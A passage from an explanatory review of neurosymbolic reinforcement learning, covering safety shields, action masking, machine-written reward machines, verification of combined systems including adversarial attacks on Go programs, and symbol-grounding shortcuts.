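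Safety did not reduce REVEL's reward much. Its performance was comparable to DDPG's or better on seven tasks. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four tasks, which suggests that updating the shield helps. But REVEL started with a safe shield and a model of the environment, both built by hand, and the baselines had neither. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the advantage comes from REVEL's design rather than from this extra knowledge.

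The main drawback was computing time. Constructing shields took 87% of the training time on average, excluding two tasks with simple safety requirements, where it took less than 10%. The share was highest in a driving task with random noise, where REVEL spent about seven hours on shields and 16 minutes on the network.

REVEL's guarantee also holds only if the hand-built model covers the worst that the environment can do. If the robot in the example could drift by 1 instead of 0.5, the monitor would still allow a move of +1 from position 8.5, and the robot could end up at 10.5. The proofs in the experiments cover only a fixed number of steps. Anderson and colleagues warn that inexperienced users who describe the environment or the safety requirement badly could feel safer than they should.

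The survey describes the proof differently. It says that REVEL is "formally verified using the Coq proof assistant" and that this ensures it has no runtime errors. Coq is software for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The accepted manuscript of the survey has the same sentence. But Anderson and colleagues do not mention Coq or claim to have verified REVEL's own code. Their proofs concern how each shield behaves in the model of the environment, and REVEL produces a new proof whenever it changes the shield. A reader of the survey would therefore expect a guarantee about the software that REVEL does not offer. The survey also calls the symbolic part a "differentiable symbolic planner", although the shield is a set of linear rules and does no planning.

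### Rules that depend on what a network perceives

REVEL's agents receive their states as numbers, but a robot with a camera needs a neural network to work out where things are. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantee then depends on assumptions about perception as well as the environment. Three other papers from 2026 give some indication of how well rules work when a network supplies the facts, and how much the rules explain.

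In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) test agents on puzzles such as Sudoku, including a version with images of handwritten digits. *Action masking* sets the probability of a forbidden action to zero and scales up the others. If a policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is forbidden, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. People write the rules, for example that a 1 can go in a cell only if its row and column have no other 1. Feedback on whether moves break the rules trains a network to describe the board, and a logical circuit excludes impossible descriptions, such as two numbers in one cell. The system then masks the moves that the rules forbid under the most likely description.

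Across 16 tasks, the agent broke the rules in 0.1% to 6.1% of episodes, compared with 14.9% to 100% for PPO, a standard deep RL algorithm. A version of PPO that was penalized for violations still broke the rules in every episode on 13 of the tasks. Masking is much more effective here than a penalty, but it does not eliminate violations. The mask applies the rules to the network's reading of the board, so if the network misreads a digit, the mask can allow a forbidden move.

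In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to images of real robots. Experts write the safety rules, for example that holding scissors close to a person is unsafe. A network learns the *predicates*, the conditions in these rules, and scores how true each one is. If "holding scissors" scores 0.9 and "close to a person" scores 0.8, the system multiplies them to give "unsafe" a score of 0.72. An engineer who disagrees with the result can see whether the system misjudged the scissors or the distance.

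The system judged 92% of test scenes correctly when one model handled all seven tasks. That accuracy is useful for finding and diagnosing hazards, but an 8% error rate is far too high for a safety guarantee. Ye and colleagues note that the system can also miss a hazard if no rule covers it or if the object detector misses an object. Because it processes single still images, it cannot tell that an object is about to fall.

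The explanations are also incomplete. Marra and colleagues observe that such explanations accurately describe the symbolic reasoning but not how the network arrived at its symbols. An engineer can see that the network gave "close to a person" a score of 0.8, but would need other methods to find out why.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, argue that rules for every small movement soon become too complicated to read. In their system, NEXUS, the rules instead form a *meta-policy* that chooses among skills, and a separate network carries out each one. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, the skills include shooting enemies and surfacing for oxygen. A large language model helps write the rules and a reward for each skill.

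In the fully symbolic version of NEXUS, only one rule can apply at a time, so a person can always trace the choice of skill to a particular rule. Another version allows several rules to apply and has a network choose among the skills they permit. This avoids a long list of exceptions but makes part of the choice hard to interpret. Emunds and colleagues report that NEXUS is competitive with deep RL and less prone to exploiting flaws in the reward, in experiments that supplied the objects' positions directly. In both versions a network still does the steering, so knowing exactly why the submarine is surfacing doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the sharks on the way up.

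## The four open problems and where they stand

Most of the systems discussed so far depend on rules that people wrote, and many need a neural network to supply the facts. Acharya and colleagues list both dependencies among the four problems they considered open in 2023. The other two are how to verify a neurosymbolic system and which learning algorithms suit it. Foundation models, large models trained on broad data, can now write much of the symbolic knowledge, but progress on the other problems has been slower.

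### Generating symbolic knowledge automatically

In 2023, experts usually wrote the rules by hand, which Acharya and colleagues call laborious and hard to scale. They write that software could already build knowledge graphs fairly well, but that few researchers had worked on learning logical rules from data. Even for the small automaton in the key-and-door task, someone has to choose the stages, decide which events lead from one to the next, and write code that detects those events. A mistake in any of these steps can cause the agent to be rewarded for the wrong thing.

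Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, give all of this work to a foundation model such as GPT-4o. Given a description of the task and a picture of the environment, the model writes a *reward machine*, which is an automaton that rewards the agent for progress. It also writes Python code to detect events and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". Another model criticises the draft, and a person can correct it too. During training, the agent's network receives the current instruction as a list of numbers. Similar instructions have similar numbers, so what the agent learns about red keys can help it with blue ones.

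Creus Castanver and colleagues tested the method on three long tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the agent has to find keys, clear obstacles and open doors in the right order. A DQN agent with the machine-written automata earned close to the maximum reward on all three. Plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus, and a language model acting directly made no progress. In a world modelled on Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond, and only the diamond brought a reward. An agent trained by PPO learned the whole sequence with the automaton but barely got past the start without it.

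The survey named Minecraft and XLand, a collection of open-ended games, as environments not yet explored in neurosymbolic RL. Creus Castanver and colleagues also used a grid-based version of XLand, where an agent trained on two tasks solved, without further training, a new task made up of familiar steps.

These results show that a foundation model can write automata good enough to learn from, but the main experiments do not compare them with automata written by experts. It is also hard to tell how often the models make mistakes. Creus Castanver and colleagues had several open-source models write automata and code for 1,000 XLand tasks. Larger models were much more reliable, but the judge was another language model, which may have missed some of the errors. The extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the automaton is well designed, so a person still has good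 reason to check it.

An automaton written before training cannot include facts that nobody knew at the time, such as where the walls of a maze are. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent add such facts as it goes. A symbolic planner keeps a map and plans a route, assuming that unexplored squares are open. A neural policy, trained beforehand in a space without walls, steers towards the next point on the route. If the policy fails to reach that point, the system updates the map and the planner looks for another route.

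Panda and colleagues compared this with RGL, a method that maps the whole maze before it plans, and gave both methods the same steering policy. Across 50 pairs of starting points and goals, their agent first reached its goal after an average of 65 steps in the easiest maze, while RGL needed 2,080. In the hardest maze, it needed 209 steps and RGL needed 17,456. RGL's map should be useful when the agent has many goals to reach, and RGL did have an advantage at first, but the new method caught up after about 25 goals and then outperformed it.

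Prior knowledge helped even more. In a test with three mazes of equal size, an agent given those three as the possible mazes averaged 46 steps, while one that only replanned at each obstacle averaged 88.

This agent only fills in a map, and people decided in advance that the map would be made of squares and walls. ARM-FM does define its own stages and events, but it relies on the foundation model's existing knowledge. Neither method learns general rules from the agent's own experience, the part of the problem that Acharya and colleagues called underexplored.

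### Verifying and validating combined systems

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification captures what people need. Acharya and colleagues wrote that neurosymbolic RL lacked methods for both, and gave Go as an example. A program had surpassed the best human players in 2016, yet in early 2023 a person defeated a program of the same kind.

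The win relied on an attack that Wang and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It wins by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to defend it in time. The team's Go expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

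KataGo combines a network with tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero does, so it would presumably count as neurosymbolic in the survey. The search follows the rules of Go exactly but relies on the network to judge positions. The attack could succeed even when KataGo made ten million search steps per move, so more search did not solve the problem.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training data. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), this made the attack harder but did not stop it. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added positions from that attacker too, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo using 65,536 search steps per move. The attacks used shapes that a human player can easily handle.

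Attacks like these can reveal failures, but they cannot show that none are left. A proof could do so in principle. Go has exact rules, so an engineer would already have the model of the game that was missing for Atari Pong. The obstacle is that Go has far too many possible positions to check one by one.

In their 2024 survey, Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing methods were partly sufficient for checking the neural and symbolic parts of a system separately, but that some ways of combining the parts would require adapted or new methods. They also saw great potential in using symbolic AI to check a neural network's predictions, much as a shield checks the actions a network proposes.

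Checking the whole system is still the hard part in 2026. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for cars, drones and robots in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They advise engineers to divide the system into parts rather than wait for a proof that a foundation model is correct. Each part gets a *contract*, which states what the part assumes and what it guarantees.

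Suppose a car's perception system is guaranteed to measure distances to within half a metre in clear weather, and the planner keeps a measured gap of at least two metres. The real gap is then at least a metre and a half. In fog, the assumption of clear weather fails, so the proof of that minimum gap no longer holds, even if the planner works perfectly.

Zheng and colleagues therefore add a monitor that switches to a simpler, verified controller when the assumptions behind the proof no longer hold. That controller might just brake or keep a drone hovering. The monitor resembles REVEL's shield, but REVEL's monitor assumes that the model of the environment is correct. Engineers may have to determine by testing how much perception uncertainty should trigger the switch, and Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee.

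Like Marra and colleagues, they warn that such guarantees depend on accurate perception. Existing tools can verify some networks of the size engineers use for control and perception, and researchers have verified a learned controller for emergency braking together with a model of the vehicle. Zheng and colleagues propose starting with parts whose correctness software can check independently, then moving to complete systems, and finally to unrestricted general-purpose models. They report no new experiments, so the agenda is mainly evidence of what specialists still consider unsolved.

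### Learning algorithms for both parts

Acharya and colleagues also called for new learning algorithms, because standard RL methods might not be accurate enough when symbolic reasoning is involved. They did not say what a better algorithm would do differently. Most of the 22 works they reviewed used standard algorithms, such as Q-learning and PPO, or close variants.

A network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the result. Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that the symbolic part must be *differentiable*, meaning that gradients can pass through it. A logical rule is either satisfied or broken, so a small change usually makes no difference, but the symbolic part can still supply the targets for the network's training.

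For example, suppose a network is learning to read handwritten digits and is told only that two of them add up to 17. They must be an 8 followed by a 9, or a 9 followed by an 8. If the network currently gives these readings probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the symbolic part can rule out all other readings and scale these two up to 0.75 and 0.25. The network then trains on these figures as if a person had provided them, and no gradient has to pass through the arithmetic.

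The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no symbols have about a million possible combinations, and each further symbol doubles that number. Marra and colleagues describe several ways to approximate the answer or stop the calculation early, but engineers have to check for each task whether the approximation is good enough.

An RL agent can also follow symbolic advice without any change to how its network learns. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses rules to influence the actions of a DQN agent. Such an agent normally takes a random action with probability ε, which falls during training, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. In the paper's method, SR-DQN, the rules suggest promising actions, such as picking up a key that matches the door. When the agent explores,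 a suggested action has a weight of 0.8 and each other action has a weight of 0.2. With five possible actions and one suggestion, the agent therefore follows the suggestion half the time when exploring, rather than a fifth.

When the agent is not exploring, it multiplies each action's estimated value by 1 + ε·w, where w is larger for suggested actions. The rules therefore have the most influence early in training, when the network's estimates are poor.

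The rules came from earlier research, in which software had learned them on small, simple tasks. The key-and-door rules were learned on a 5-by-5 grid with one key and one door. Veronese and colleagues then trained agents on larger grids. On an 8-by-8 grid, SR-DQN did about as well as plain DQN with one key and earned more than twice as much reward with two or four keys of different colours. It was also the only method to do acceptably on 16-by-16 grids with one or two keys, although every method did poorly with four. The reasoning added at most 5% to the training time.

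Veronese and colleagues tuned DQN on the easy grids and kept the same settings for the hard ones, because they wanted a method that would not need retuning. Retuning DQN for the hard grids might have narrowed the gap. A person also has to supply the code that turns what the agent observes into symbols such as "door" and "locked".

SR-DQN also did better than a DQN agent with a reward machine, although reward machines worked very well in the ARM-FM experiments. The two studies used different maps and gave their networks different information, so their results don't show which way of using symbolic knowledge is better.

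### Balancing reasoning and learning

SR-DQN did worse when the weight for suggested actions was close to 1, because rules from a tiny grid are only partly right on a larger one. It also did worse at weights of 0.5 or less. This is a simple case of the remaining problem on the survey's list, how to combine reasoning and learning without weakening either. Acharya and colleagues single out symbol grounding, which means making a system's internal symbols refer to what people intend. Naming a symbol "pedestrian" doesn't affect what the network learns to detect.

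Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data show only whether the car should stop. Suppose the network learns to output "red light" when it sees either one, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops exactly when it should, so its accuracy is perfect. Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

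The shortcut becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light if no pedestrians are in the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light" instead of "pedestrian", so the vehicle applies its rules correctly and drives on. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would not help, because it would only cover cases where the network outputs "pedestrian".

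More training data of the same kind would not help either, because the original rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. Marra and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a network reads three images of digits and is trained only to make the first two add up to the third. It can do this by reading every image as 0.

Labelling pedestrians and red lights separately in the training images would remove the ambiguity, and training on the rules for both vehicles at once could also help. But labels are expensive, and Marconato and colleagues say preventing shortcuts without them is still an open problem.

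Most research on reasoning shortcuts concerns systems that make predictions, but in *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) tackle grounding in RL. Their agents play Atari games using rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder", but the useful meaning of "left of" depends on the game. In Kangaroo, the player and the ladder must also be on the same platform. In Seaquest, a player can be left of a diver at any depth. Earlier systems needed an expert to define these relations for each game.

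GRAIL begins with a general definition from a large language model, in the form of a short program that scores how well "left of" describes the relative position of two objects. A small network then learns its own version of the relation by minimising

total loss = RL loss + (1 − δ · t/T) · c · D

D is the disagreement between the network's scores and the program's, c is its weight, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. The pull towards the language model's definition falls to zero by the end of training if δ is 1 and stays constant if δ is 0. The network can therefore start from the ordinary meaning of "left of" and adapt it to whatever earns reward in the game.

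Shindo and colleagues first tested the concepts in simplified games without enemies, where rules alone controlled every agent except the purely neural one. These were the average scores, with a range where they tried two language models:

| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Expert definitions | 3,683 | 983 |
| GRAIL | 3,540–3,625 | 874–981 |
| Language model's definitions, unchanged | 910–1,112 | 559–783 |
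| Learning from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| None (neural network only) | 1,045 | 453 |

GRAIL came close to the expert definitions in both games. It needed both the language model's hints and the reward in Kangaroo, but learning from reward alone worked about as well in Seaquest.

For the full games, GRAIL keeps the learned concepts fixed and trains a neural policy to work alongside the rules. The probability of each action is

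β · (probability under the neural policy) + (1 − β) · (probability under the rules)

β depends on the situation, so the neural policy can take over when an enemy is close. This is a direct attempt at the balance that Acharya and colleagues were looking for, and the results were mixed. In Kangaroo, GRAIL had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the goal only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions scored highest but never completed the main task of rescuing all six divers. One version of GRAIL completed it about once per game.

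Some of GRAIL's concepts also had the wrong meaning. In Kangaroo, "left of a ladder" sometimes applied to players near a different ladder on another platform. "On a ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top brings an especially large reward. These errors typically occurred when training didn't keep the concepts close enough to the language model's definitions. But the agent played better as its concepts moved away from those definitions, so keeping them closer is not a simple fix.

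GRAIL does not choose its own concepts or rules, and it reads the objects' positions from the game's memory. It learns what the relations between objects mean but not how to recognise the objects in an image, so it would not prevent a network from confusing pedestrians with red lights.
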